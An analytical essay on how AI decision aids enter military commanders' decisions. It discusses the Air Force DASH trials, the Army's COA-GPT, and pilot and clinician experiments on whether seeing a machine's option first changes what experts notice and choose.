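Each apparently saw the sort of problem he or she usually treated, as did the neurologist, who happened to be right. The emergency doctor also got misleading feedback, because the patient's first attack began to fade two hours after he arrived, and he went home. Unless somebody told the doctor about the later attacks, the case would have looked like a success.

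## Where does a machine's option enter the commander's decision?

Software can describe a situation before the commander recognises it, supply a plan that recognition would otherwise have brought to mind, or test a plan the commander already has. Recent US Air Force and Army trials have mostly tested software that supplies plans. The published results show that this software is very fast and that the best of it can produce more workable plans than people do on unfamiliar problems. They don't show whether the officers still sized up the situation themselves.

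Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosts the Air Force trials, told SIGNAL Media that "we always will have the human as the final decision-maker". The commander would therefore approve the plan, but could do so either after studying the battle and thinking of two alternatives or after reading one line on a screen.

### Four points of entry

Software could take over part of any step in the recognition-primed model:

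| What the software does | What it takes over | What the commander still does |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the situation | Gathering cues, and sometimes naming the type of situation | Recognises the situation, thinks of an action and checks it |
| Proposes one action | Bringing an action to mind | Sizes up the situation, then accepts, changes or rejects the action |
| Ranks a list of actions | Bringing actions to mind and weighing them | Checks the top one, or compares several |
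| Tests the commander's action | Part of the mental simulation | Recognises the situation, thinks of the action and repairs it if it fails |

Heat sensors on every floor might have shown the captain at the laundry-chute fire that it was higher than he thought, and he would still have made the rest of the decision himself. But a display could also give a conclusion, such as "shaft fire, early stage", and an officer who accepts it is relying on the software to recognise the situation. Designers could call either display an aid to situation awareness.

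Commanders already depend on other people's descriptions, and even an accurate one can go unused if the commander doesn't know how far to trust its source. At an apartment fire in the 1985 interviews, crews inside reported that the building was too dangerous and that they were retreating. According to Klein and colleagues, the commander accepted this without looking for himself because he was confident they would have gone on if they could. At the plastics factory, a captain on the roof reported that the fire was getting out of hand in a back section that the commander didn't know existed. The two men weren't used to working together, and the captain felt that the commander did not take his report seriously enough. The captain had to climb down and repeat it face to face.

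When software proposes an action, the commander may not get the cues, goals and expectancies that recognition would have supplied. If the captain at the laundry chute had read the order to send hoses upstairs on a screen, he would have had to work out for himself that his crews should get above the fire in time, unless the software also displayed that.

To rank a list, software needs a weight for each consideration. In the invented river crossing, whoever set the weights had more or less chosen the bridge. A commander who starts at the top of a ranked list is still using serial evaluation, but the order comes from the software instead of from experience. A commander who compares several entries is using the older method again, but doesn't have to write the options down.

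A machine leaves the most to the commander when it tests an option he has already thought of. In the brigade exercise, the operations officer learned what was wrong with the wood only because someone happened to object. Software could make that check every time, though it would catch only the faults its designers had thought of. The officer would still have had to think of the open ground himself.

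The same program can enter the decision at different points, depending on when the commander looks at it. Its plan is the first option if the commander has not yet formed one, but ten minutes later it may be a second opinion.

### What Klein's team predicted

In 1988 Klein and colleagues predicted that, under time pressure, decision aids that offered options would go unused or make performance worse, while aids to situation awareness would help. They reasoned that people in a hurry can't make the comparisons that a set of options requires. They added that the effect might depend on the user's experience and style of thinking.

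This argument is good against a list that the commander has to compare, but weaker against a single proposed action, because commanders in the model already check one action. A program that quickly shows one decent plan would suit a fire officer's habits much better than the aids of the 1980s did. That fit might be a problem, since an officer who rarely looks for a second option has no obvious reason to start when the software has supplied the first.

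The same decision aid could help a novice, who may have no plan or a poor one, and get in an expert's way. An expert will often have a good plan by the time the software displays one, so the display is one more thing to read.

A fair test would give experienced commanders urgent problems of a familiar kind and compare their decisions with no aid, with an aid that shows options, and with an aid that shows only the situation.

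One anecdote fits the prediction that such aids will go unused. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* (2025) mentions that DARPA, the US defence research agency, had earlier tested AI assistants in fighter cockpits. At least one pilot was convinced the assistant would endanger him and switched it off before it could help.

### Why mosaic warfare needs a machine to compose the options

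Some military thinkers want software to supply the options. In mosaic warfare, a concept DARPA has promoted, a force consists of many small units, such as drones, sensors and missile launchers, which software recombines for each task. Under the slogan "human command, machine control", the commander sets the task, the software works out which units could carry it out together, and the commander approves a plan.

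The case for having a machine suggest options rests mostly on the number of possible combinations. A commander with four companies can keep the sensible arrangements in mind, but there are 142,506 ways to choose five units out of 30, before anyone decides what each unit should do. Units also drop out when the enemy destroys them or jams their radios, so a combination that was possible an hour ago may not be possible now.

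Experience also helps less with a force like this, because a commander gets little practice with a combination of units that has never existed before. The commander might still be good at recognising what the enemy is doing. If so, it would make sense for the software to compose the force and the commander to interpret the battle, but the slogan leaves unclear who does the interpreting.

### Three hundred answers to one problem

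The Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) are the best-publicised trials of software that composes options. In each two-week event, programmers build tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, and test the tools on simulated problems. After the first event, held in Las Vegas in April 2025, the colonel in charge said that machine support could greatly reduce decision time and improve decisions (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). Deb Henley writes for the public affairs office of the Air Force wing involved, so her articles are the official account.

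In DASH 2, in the summer of 2025, crews had to choose the best available weapon for an already identified target. Six companies and an Air Force team watched crews do this without help, then designed tools to assist them. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* that two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

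That is about 300 solutions per problem. Major General Robert Claude, who took part, told The War Zone that crews working by hand took about 16 minutes to come up with three. A battle manager would need 25 minutes to read all 300 at five seconds each, so the ranking matters at least as much as the number of solutions. DefenseScoop quoted Colonel John Ohlund, the programme's director, as saying that the tools ranked their recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation. A commander who looks only at the top few therefore depends on how well the software represents that intent.

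Official figures for the gain differ. Claude said the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds. That is 120 times faster than the crews, with roughly three times as many options. Ohlund said the machines were 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many options. The two men may have been talking about different tools or counting different things.

Henley describes the machine's accuracy as on par with the crews'. One company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and Ohlund said that a single fix would have raised this above 90%. As an example of a possible error, Claude said a tool might match an infrared-guided weapon to a target without allowing for cloud. He thought two weeks was too short to build in all the necessary checks, and that a person would have to review the results for the foreseeable future.

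A fault like this probably affects many options at once. If the top recommendation ignores the cloud, the next several may too, so having 300 options is less of a safeguard than it sounds. A battle manager who had already thought about the weather would see the problem immediately, but one who checked only whether the weapon could reach the target might not.

### DASH 3 and the 97% figure

In DASH 3, held in September 2025, the tools had to produce whole courses of action. Some problems were ordinary Air Force work, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft after an attack on their base. Others were more obscure, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

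Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People's plans met the same standard 48% of the time. People typically took about 19 minutes to produce a plan, while Ohlund said the machines could generate a course of action in under a minute. He also said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output that a program presents as sound.

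At first sight, this is strong evidence against the 1988 prediction. At least some participants also came to like the tools. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen of an airborne air control squadron told Henley she had been sceptical, but that the software "gave us a solid starting point to build from". She called some of its plans roughly "80% solutions", imperfect but useful, and said this made her trust it more.

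In Klein's model, recognition supplies the starting point. If Nguyen's crew began with the machine's plan, they joined the decision at the checking stage. But they may well have sized up the problem first. Her comment doesn't settle which happened, and it comes from an official press release, which was unlikely to feature the least satisfied participant.

### Who the software beat

The organisers of DASH 3 deliberately gave the human operators unfamiliar problems. Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026) that the team had taken the operators "outside of their comfort zone" and given them an hour for problems that combined air, sea, space and other operations. Most of the operators had trained and worked mainly on air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience with electronic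 warfare.

They also used stand-in data, because the real performance figures for weapons and networks are classified and getting new software cleared to use them can take months. Everyone received about 20 pages of unclassified briefing, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers and their chances of defeating a given target. Under deliberate time pressure, people often forgot or misremembered these figures, while the best tools retained all of them.

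These officers were in much the same position as the fire chiefs at the pumping station, and Klein's team would not have expected people in that position to recognise a good first option. We can infer little from a score of 48% under these conditions about what an experienced battle manager would think of during a familiar airstrike. The score is good evidence that software can help people who face situations beyond their experience, as commanders in a real war often will.

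Before the test, the company behind the 97% result adjusted the briefing's spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. A commander whose situation changes overnight may not have programmers on hand to do this.

Comparing the best tool with typical human performance also favors the software. If seven crews had competed, the best would probably have beaten 48% too. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives the other tools' scores or says who graded the plans or whether the graders knew which plans came from a machine.

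Another gap was that the organisers couldn't fully simulate weather, so people added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97% figure therefore doesn't show that the tools would now account for a cloud between an infrared weapon and its target.

A plan could count as viable without being the best available, which is also the standard a fireground commander uses. The result is therefore more relevant to the recognition-primed model than a contest to find the optimal plan would have been. If the 97% held in practice, the first plan on the screen would nearly always be good enough, and a commander in a hurry would lose little on average by taking it. The main risk would be failing to spot the 3% of plans that are not viable.

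An event where people have come to try out the tools can't really disprove the prediction that options will go unused. The prediction that the options will make performance worse is about what a person decides with the aid, but the published DASH 3 figures compare machine-made plans with human-made ones. Finding out whether the officers' own recognition changed would require recording, before they saw the machine's plan, what they thought was going on and what they would have done. Controlled experiments on people shown machine options are a better source of evidence.

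The Air Force may know more than it has published. The final demonstrations in DASH 2 compared crews alone with crews using the tools, and researchers collected data on the operators' performance, workload and teamwork. Henley reports the conclusion that the software speeds up decisions "while keeping humans at the center of the process", but does not say how anyone measured whether humans stayed at the center.

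### Joining the tools together

Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's outline of how a crew produces an executable plan. In May 2026 the Air Force tried joining three steps in a larger experiment called MASH, which DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* describes. One tool identified and categorised what appeared in the incoming data, another matched it with available weapons or other capabilities, and a third generated courses of action. Different companies built the tools used in each simulation, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed the data between them.

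This puts software into the decision at two points, describing the situation and proposing what to do about it. If the first tool mistakes an airliner for a bomber, the others will produce a sensible plan for dealing with a bomber, and an officer who reads only the plan will find nothing wrong with it. Even fairly good tools can be unreliable in combination. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three will be right only about 73% of the time.

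The misidentification could be the worst of the three errors, because the right action often depends on what the contact is, as it did on the AEGIS cruisers. Someone who wanted to keep human recognition in the process would probably start by having a person confirm the first tool's output.

Ohlund, by contrast, told DefenseScoop that battle managers don't have the authority to order a space or cyber operation, so like any good staff officer they prepare options for a general. He wants computers to produce the best possible "menu of decisions" instead. On this view the software replaces the staff more than the commander, who was already choosing from other people's options. But the battle managers would also have noticed an option that made no sense.

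The analysis of MASH was still under way when Ohlund spoke, but he said the early signs again pointed to much faster decisions. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that with the tool they could finish five or six in that time. His account at least describes people using the software, rather than the software running on its own. But his team had also had a week's practice, so we can't attribute all of the gain to the tool.

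Sochia's figures work out to about ten minutes per tasking. If the tools were as fast as those of 2025, they took only seconds of that, and people used the rest. It would be useful to know how much of that time people spent checking the options and how much they spent understanding the problem.

Another DASH followed in July 2026. Teams built tools that recommended actions against targets and generated rapid courses of action, according to Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, published by Air Combat Command. In the scenarios, the rules of engagement changed while the crew was working, which is a harder test than a fixed briefing. The article gives no figures for speed or for the quality of the plans.

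She does quote Elizabeth Frost, who led the laboratory's part, as finding that a well-designed team of people and machines can "free up an operator's cognitive resources". That could support either side of the argument. An officer with spare attention might use it to study the situation, as Klein's team hoped aids would encourage, or might take on five more taskings.

Ohlund told Henley that the programme was moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would be closer to what commanders face, but they would also make a figure like 97% harder to produce, because the graders might disagree about which plans would work.

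### Planning systems for armies

Armies want similar help with the slower work of planning ground operations. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose a South Korean design that covers planning from analyzing the mission to selecting a course of action. The system starts by studying the terrain and the enemy. They warn that plans based on a poor prediction of the enemy's actions may fail. They also note that secrecy has left few public evaluations of complete systems, so outsiders cannot easily judge how mature these systems are.

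Park and colleagues cite reports that the US military has used Claude, Anthropic's language model, within an intelligence platform called the Maven Smart System to help analyse intelligence and prioritise possible targets. If the reports are right, software has already both described the situation and ranked the choices in real operations.

COA-GPT, the US Army's experimental planner, uses generative AI to produce courses of action for staffs to compare. The Army Research Laboratory took it to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July 2026. DVIDS, the US military's news distribution service, reported that the aim was to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds. The report includes no results on how good the plans were or how often officers changed them.

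COA-GPT addresses the old complaint that developing several courses of action takes too long. It could also end the staged briefing, because a program can supply serious alternatives in place of the fillers. But Schmitt and Klein object that the most experienced person only picks a plan at the end, and that is still true when a program writes all the plans.

Leaders can draw on a shared map to show the software what they want, and how they use the map may determine whether the machine's option comes before or after their own idea. A commander who sketches an attack from the north, with a feint at the bridge, has already recognised the situation and thought of a plan. The software then works out the details, as Schmitt and Klein wanted a staff to do. If the commander only circles a town and asks for options, the idea comes from the software. A log of the time saved would look the same in both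 cases.

Amar Marathe, who manages the laboratory's programme, said that "we are not replacing Soldiers with AI". The laboratory plans to study later how generative AI changes the traditional work of planning staffs and which mental skills planners will need most.

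## Does seeing a machine's option first change what experienced people notice and choose?

It can, at least for airline pilots. In two small experiments thirty years apart, more pilots chose a flawed route or airport when software suggested it, and few of those who chose it had considered its flaws. But when the suggestion was sound, pilots who saw it sometimes did better than pilots who planned alone. Doctors in a recent trial also did better with an AI system's opinion than without one.

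A commander who approves a machine's plan to attack from the north may have had no plan and adopted the machine's. He may have intended to attack from the south and changed his mind after seeing the machine's plan, or he may have already decided on the north and used the machine's plan as a check. He gives the same order in all three cases, so to tell them apart, researchers need a record of what he was thinking before the machine's option appeared. Most experiments don't keep a complete one.

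### Thirty pilots and four storms

The closest early experiment is more than thirty years old. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to replan flights that had run into bad weather. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. They spent about an hour and a half learning the software, then worked through four cases while thinking aloud. The researchers randomly gave ten pilots each version of the software:

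- **Sketching:** the pilot drew a route on a map, point by point, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- **Asking:** the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and have the computer find the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic:** the pilot had all the same tools, but the computer also displayed a route as soon as the case began. This route avoided all forecast turbulence and rain.

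Only the automatic version showed pilots an option first. Those pilots knew they could accept it, keep the original route or develop a route of their own. All three groups could look at the same weather data.

| | Sketching | Asking | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: took the computer's route | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Case 2: went north, the better way | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
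| Case 3: took the poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Case 4: took the northern route | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In Case 1, a line of thunderstorms lay across the path of a flight from Portland to the Chicago area, and all 30 pilots went north around it. The computer's route turned back towards the destination fairly early and passed close to the storm. Nearly everyone who had the computer's help took that route, while six of the ten sketching pilots stayed further north.

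The pilots' spoken thoughts explain the difference. Pilots who sketched a route had to decide at one point whether to keep going or turn south, so they zoomed in and saw how close the southern turn came to the storm. They then wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved further than forecast. Of the 20 pilots who had the computer's help, 18 looked at the route on a map of the whole country, saw that it cleared the storm and didn't look closely at that choice.

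Either route was reasonable, so nobody made a mistake. But the groups thought about different things, even though similar numbers in each displayed the radar, the weather fronts and the winds. The one clear difference in what they displayed was the jet routes, the marked airways between navigation points, which all ten sketching pilots displayed but only five of the automatic group did. Layton and colleagues objected to calling the automatic group "overreliant", because the label doesn't explain how the software changed those pilots' thinking. They thought that having to draw each leg of the route made the sketching pilots question the forecast.

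The researchers had predicted that suggestions might make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they too hadn't noticed that this would matter in Case 1.

In Case 2, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, could pass north or south of a storm. The south looked easier because the storm was smaller there, but it had headwinds. Four of the pilots who sketched routes went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in that group had never looked at the winds. In the group that could ask the computer for a route, only three of the ten pilots looked at the winds, yet nine went north. The computer had already allowed for the wind, so this group chose better even though they noticed less.

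### A forecast treated as fact

Layton and colleagues designed Case 3 to make the computer fail. Thunderstorms were scattered across the route from Cheyenne, Wyoming, to San Antonio, Texas, and the computer's search treated the forecast as certain. The automatic version therefore first suggested an eastern route that ran between two severe storms. Those storms could easily have merged, and the route passed very close to an intense forecast storm. A western route was better. Pilots who asked the computer for a route got the eastern one if they allowed no turbulence or rain, and the western one if they allowed a little of both.

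One pilot in the sketching group chose the eastern route, as did three who could ask for a route and four who were shown it automatically. Smith, McCoy and colleagues' longer NASA report on the experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, says one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. That is accurate, but the difference is three people. If the design had made no difference, and five of the 20 pilots in the sketching and automatic groups would have chosen the eastern route anyway, a split at least this uneven would occur about 30% of the time. The numbers are too small to show much without the pilots' comments.

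Most pilots in the automatic group did not accept the suggestion without thinking. Nine of the ten worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the sketching group and three of those who could ask. So at least three of the four pilots in the automatic group who took the bad route had also looked at an alternative.

Several pilots in the automatic group came up with a western route but dropped it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. They had no other alternative in mind, so they went back to the computer's suggestion, the eastern route. They gave no sign of asking what would happen on that route if the forecast was wrong.

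Nobody had properly checked the last option left, which is a familiar weakness of elimination by aspects. The machine's suggestion has an advantage here simply because it is already on the screen when every other option has been ruled out. One pilot who accepted it told the researchers afterwards that he preferred the western route. He apparently knew enough to reject the suggestion but didn't use that knowledge in time.

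One pilot who sketched his own plan also reached the bad route without any suggestion, because he chose each next point to avoid the nearest storm and never compared east with west as a whole. Afterwards, he also preferred the western route. Another sketching pilot went around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Sketching made pilots think more about the forecast, but it didn't guarantee a good plan.

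The records of the routes each pilot explored show that few pilots simply adopted the suggestion in Case 3, but not how often it led someone away from a better idea. The suggested eastern route was on the screen from the start, so nobody knows what these pilots would have thought of first. Some may have favoured the western route and given it up, and others may have drawn it only for comparison.

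In Case 4, the computer's suggestion had little effect. An isolated storm near Dallas lay in the way of a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans. Going north was slightly quicker and used about 2% less fuel than going south, but the storm was drifting north, and pilots normally try to pass upwind of a storm. Seven of the automatic group took the computer's northern route, against five in each of the other groups, a difference that could easily be chance. Layton and colleagues thought the software mattered less here because there were fewer routes to choose from. The suggestion also conflicted with a rule the pilots knew, which may have given them a reason to question it.

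The team then repeated the experiment with 27 dispatchers, the airline staff who plan and follow flights from the ground. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, which reports this second experiment, describes the set-up as identical. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) drew on both groups in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*. They concluded that a suggestion early in a person's own evaluation of a problem can influence how they size up the situation, as well as how they judge the alternatives.

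For a commander who relies on recognition, the effect on sizing up the situation is more worrying. Commanders have a good chance of noticing that a proposed action doesn't fit the situation if they have read it correctly, but they may not notice if the proposal has already shaped their reading.

### The same question in 2024

The flight-planning software was primitive by current standards, but a recent experiment with more realistic tasks points the same way. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, put 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator and had each of them make three diversion decisions, which means choosing another airport when a flight can't reach its destination. Eight pilots used each version of a tablet program:

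- **Baseline:** a table of nearby airports with their weather, runways and so on, and no AI.
- **Recommendations:** the same table, but once an emergency began, the program ranked the airports and marked up to three as recommended.
- **Continuous support:** no recommendations. The program coloured possible problems at nearby airports yellow or red, both during normal flight and in the emergency.
- **Both:** continuous support during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

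The "AI" was a scoring formula that the researchers tuned by hand, but it used so many criteria that pilots would have struggled to work out why one airport ranked above another.

This is close to a fair test of the 1988 prediction that, under time pressure, software that offered options would fail and aids to situation awareness would help.

In the most revealing scenario, pilots flying from Egypt to Hamburg learned about an hour before landing that a power cut had closed Hamburg airport. The program recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, which has good connections to Hamburg. But every other flight to Hamburg also needed somewhere to land, and Hanover was filling up. The program did not account for this traffic.

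The researchers had told all the pilots that the AI considered only what was in the table, and had encouraged them to think beyond it. They told any pilot who mentioned traffic that Hanover was running out of room, so anyone who still chose Hanover hadn't thought to ask about traffic.

| | Baseline | Recommendations | Continuous support | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
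| Rejected Hanover because of traffic | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The remaining pilots went to Berlin for other reasons, such as its being closer.

Zhang and colleagues found a statistically significant increase only for recommendations compared with the baseline (p = 0.02). This result would have narrowly missed the usual threshold if they had corrected for making three comparisons. Pilots with recommendations were six times as likely to choose Hanover, but plausible values range from slightly less likely to 39 times as likely. It is reasonable to believe there was an effect, since the result matches the prediction and the older experiment, but the estimate is too imprecise to establish its size.

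The pilots weren't in a hurry, and all eight in the recommendation group considered airports they had looked for themselves, mostly by asking what the airline preferred or looking for familiar names. The airline's preferences included Hanover, which must have made the recommendation look better, although pilots in the baseline group could ask the same question and seven of them chose Berlin. Three of the eight set the recommendations aside to think for themselves, and two of those three were the only pilots in the group who considered traffic.

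Software can also steer a choice without recommending anything. With continuous support alone, half the pilots chose Hanover. Berlin and some other airports had slightly wet runways, which the program coloured red. Pilots in the baseline group hardly mentioned the wet runways. Pilots who saw the colour agreed that the wetness didn't matter, but many found the red hard to ignore. One said the red was partly why he had looked at Hanover. Klein's team would have called this program an aid to situation awareness. It seems to have worked better than recommendations but worse than the plain table, though the study was too small to establish either difference.

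### When agreement is not influence

In another scenario, a passenger had a heart attack halfway between Tenerife and the European mainland. The program recommended landing at Casablanca. Four pilots who had helped design the scenarios had said they would rather stay in Europe, either by landing at Faro in Portugal or by returning to Tenerife, so the researchers expected the other pilots to resist the recommendation.

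All 24 pilots with AI support chose Casablanca, but so did seven of the eight pilots in the baseline group. The choice is therefore not strong evidence that pilots deferred to the machine. Fourteen pilots, spread across all the groups, said they would normally prefer Faro, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer and the passenger might die.

Agreement with a machine means little unless we know what people would have chosen without it. At Hanover, 6 in 8 people chose the recommended option when they were shown recommendations, and 1 in 8 chose it when they weren't. At Casablanca, the figures were 8 in 8 and 7 in 8. Only the difference at Hanover suggests that the machine changed anything.

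The heart-attack scenario also produced the clearest cases of checking. Pilots with continuous support used the quiet part of the flight to decide where they would go if something urgent happened, and many settled on Casablanca. For pilots who had both kinds of support, the recommendation then confirmed a plan they already had. They decided 82 seconds faster on average than pilots with recommendations only, who had to start from the machine's answer and judge whether it was good. The difference fell slightly short of statistical significance.

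This advantage depended on the pilots having prepared for the kind of emergency they faced. An engine failure after take-off from Geneva kept them busy for several minutes, and by then the aircraft had moved and their earlier picture of the nearby airports was out of date. At Hamburg, they had prepared for an urgent landing but instead had plenty of time and needed an airport that suited the passengers. In both cases, Zhang and colleagues found less evidence of pilots carrying out an earlier plan.

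Recommendations did save time after the engine failure. Pilots in all three AI groups decided about 85 to 119 seconds faster than the baseline group, and nearly everyone chose Paris Charles de Gaulle. But pilots given only recommendations were never significantly faster than those given continuous support. One pilot thought people would feel obliged to question the computer while also trying to use everything it offered, and would "need ages to figure it all out".

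The results don't support the 1988 prediction very well. In the urgent heart-attack scenario, the pilots used the recommendations, and their choices were no worse. The apparent harm came in the Hamburg scenario, where they had time to think. Perhaps the prediction was wrong about time pressure, or perhaps Casablanca was so clear a choice that no software would have led them away from it.

Under time pressure, the pilots behaved rather like fireground commanders, evaluating options serially, but the table set the order. They tended to look only at the first airport listed and check for reasons to reject it. Without recommendations, the table listed the nearest airport first, so even a simple sorting rule could supply the first option.

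The think-aloud recordings are better than the final choices for telling adoption, pull and checking apart, because a pilot who says "Casablanca, if it's urgent" before the emergency has clearly formed a plan. But pilots may also form plans without saying them aloud. Zhang and colleagues thought pilots used some of the AI features without being fully aware of it, and so were less likely to mention them.

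### Who should answer first?

One way to record an expert's own idea is to ask for it before showing the machine's. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians worked on diagnostic problems with a specially adapted version of GPT, OpenAI's language model. The AI gave its opinion before the clinician in one version and after the clinician in the other. It then combined the two opinions in a summary that pointed out where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each point.

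The clinicians improved even when they had to answer before seeing the AI's view. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, those who got the AI's view as a second opinion scored 14.9% higher on clinically actionable decisions than with conventional resources alone. Clinicians took an average of 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 seconds when the AI did, a difference that could have been due to chance. In a later analysis limited to participants who had followed the procedure as planned, the gap was 92 seconds and statistically significant.

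Unexpectedly, the AI was also influenced by going second. When the researchers reviewed a sample of 58 cases, they found that it had often mirrored the clinician's thinking, although they had instructed it to reason independently.

A second opinion that copies the first is useless as a check. Suppose a doctor and a machine each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will both be right 64% of the time and both be wrong 4% of the time. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64 out of 68), so the doctor has good reason to feel more confident. If the machine just repeats the doctor's answer, they always agree but are right only 80% of the time, and the doctor may feel as confident as if the machine had answered independently.

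The same thing could happen with planning software that starts from a commander's sketch. If the software returns a polished version of his plan, he might take this as support for the plan, even though the software never evaluated another.

The order of answers also determines what a study can measure. When clinicians answer first, researchers can see whether each one kept the original diagnosis or moved towards the AI's, and whether the move was an improvement. This lets them tell checking from pull, and the design rules out adoption. When the AI answers first, a matching diagnosis could result from any of the three. The trial shows that experts can benefit from a machine's opinion without seeing it first, but researchers can't tell from a better score how a clinician who did see it first reached a diagnosis.

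Zhang and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which people saw a recommendation only after making an initial decision. This reduced overreliance, but people liked the software less. Most research of this kind has used simple tasks and members of the public. Some of the pilots also suggested showing the recommendation after an initial decision. An option from a senior colleague can have the same effect as one from a machine. One pilot said that in his own cockpit, if a captain names an airport before asking the first officer, the first officer will probably just say "let's do it".

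### When experts ignore good advice

Experts don't always accept a machine's answer, and sometimes they would do better if they did. The medical reference service epocrates reports a comparison in which GPT-4 alone reached a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, while physicians using the same model scored 76%. If the physicians had adopted its answers, they should have scored much closer to 92%. Some may have trusted their own diagnosis over a better one, and others may have asked the model only narrow questions and never seen its answer to the whole case.

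The same article describes a review of 106 experiments on people working with AI. Working together improved the results when people were better at the task than the machine, and made them worse when the machine was better. This seems to fit both the doctors and the pilots. The pilots knew more than the software about volatile storms and crowded airports, so they needed to rely on their own judgment. The doctors were using a model that was apparently better than they were at written cases, so they needed to defer to it more often. But people in the middle of a decision often can't tell whether they or the machine is better at the task.

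Experts may also accept part of a recommendation. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of clinicians who received advice with several components and adopted some while overruling others. In their own experiment, a few pilots edited the program's criteria to see whether their preferred airport would then rank first. Most of those who succeeded took the result as confirmation, which is doubtful because they had changed the criteria to produce it. One pilot couldn't get the result he wanted and reconsidered the problem.

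A military plan has many components, and an officer might accept the machine's route, change the timing and reject its use of artillery. A study that logs only "accepted" or "rejected" would leave out most of what the officer contributed.

People who make the same final choices may understand the situation quite differently. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) used data from 180 people recruited online who worked with an AI system that recommended decisions. Some saw information about the situation that the AI had used, some saw a one-sentence explanation of its recommendation, some saw both, and some saw neither. The information and the explanations led to equal agreement on final decisions. But people who saw the information were less likely to rely on the AI when they shouldn't have, and were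 better at identifying the conditions in which it went wrong.

The participants were not experts, and the researchers took the data for two of the four groups from earlier experiments, which weakens the comparison. Their explanation still fits what happened to the pilots. Srivastava and Feigh argue that software of this kind usually observes and interprets the situation, and leaves the person to approve the result. People then rely on it too much because they have skipped forming their own judgment of the situation, which is the stage where expertise matters most in the recognition-primed model.

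### What about officers?

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, review systems that armed forces use or may soon use, and note a frequent objection that decision-support software will worsen both automation bias and a bias towards acting rather than waiting. They also cite a 2026 analysis by Lushenko of how AI affects strategic-level decisions in the US military. People making strategic decisions usually have longer to think than those fighting a fire or directing a platoon, and often have little practice with the particular choice they face, so a finding about them wouldn't automatically apply to a commander who has two minutes.

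Wood and colleagues mainly warn against that sort of generalisation. They argue that a criticism of one type of military system often doesn't apply to another, and they discuss intelligence-processing software separately from software that nominates targets. The pilots' trouble with the red highlights suggests that an officer may well be sceptical of a proposed target but much less sceptical of a coloured symbol on a map. A single figure for "automation bias among officers" would hide this difference.

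The published results of the Air Force's DASH trials don't compare operators' decisions with and without the machine, so the experiments on pilots and doctors are better evidence on this question.

### How far can pilots and doctors stand in for commanders?

Pilots are the better substitute for commanders. In both experiments, they had to find a way through a changing situation using a map, an uncertain forecast and limited fuel, with other people's lives depending on the result. A commander moving a column past a flooded river has a similar problem. The software in both experiments also failed in a way that military software might. It correctly handled the information it had but left out something an experienced person would know.

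The pilots' experience is harder to compare. Those in the 2024 study had a median of 2,500 flying hours, and all but two were first officers. They had made a median of only one or two diversions, so they were fairly new to the decision under study. Many commanders are in the same position, with long service but few real battles. The fire officers whom Klein's team interviewed had seen far more fires than these pilots had made diversions, and might have been quicker to notice that a suggestion was wrong.

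Layton and colleagues found no apparent link between pilots' performance and the amount or type of flying they had done. This is mild evidence that experience doesn't protect people from a bad suggestion. But all 30 pilots were experienced, and a study with ten people in each group would detect only a large difference.

Training could also matter. Airlines teach pilots to establish the facts, list the options and weigh the risks before deciding, and the pilots in the 2024 study did this without being asked. Officers learn a similar procedure for planning but may not use it in a crisis. If people trained to consider several options can still miss the crowded airport, those who usually act on one option may be at greater risk. But a commander who recognises the situation at once may have a plan before the software suggests one, and would then use the suggestion as a check.

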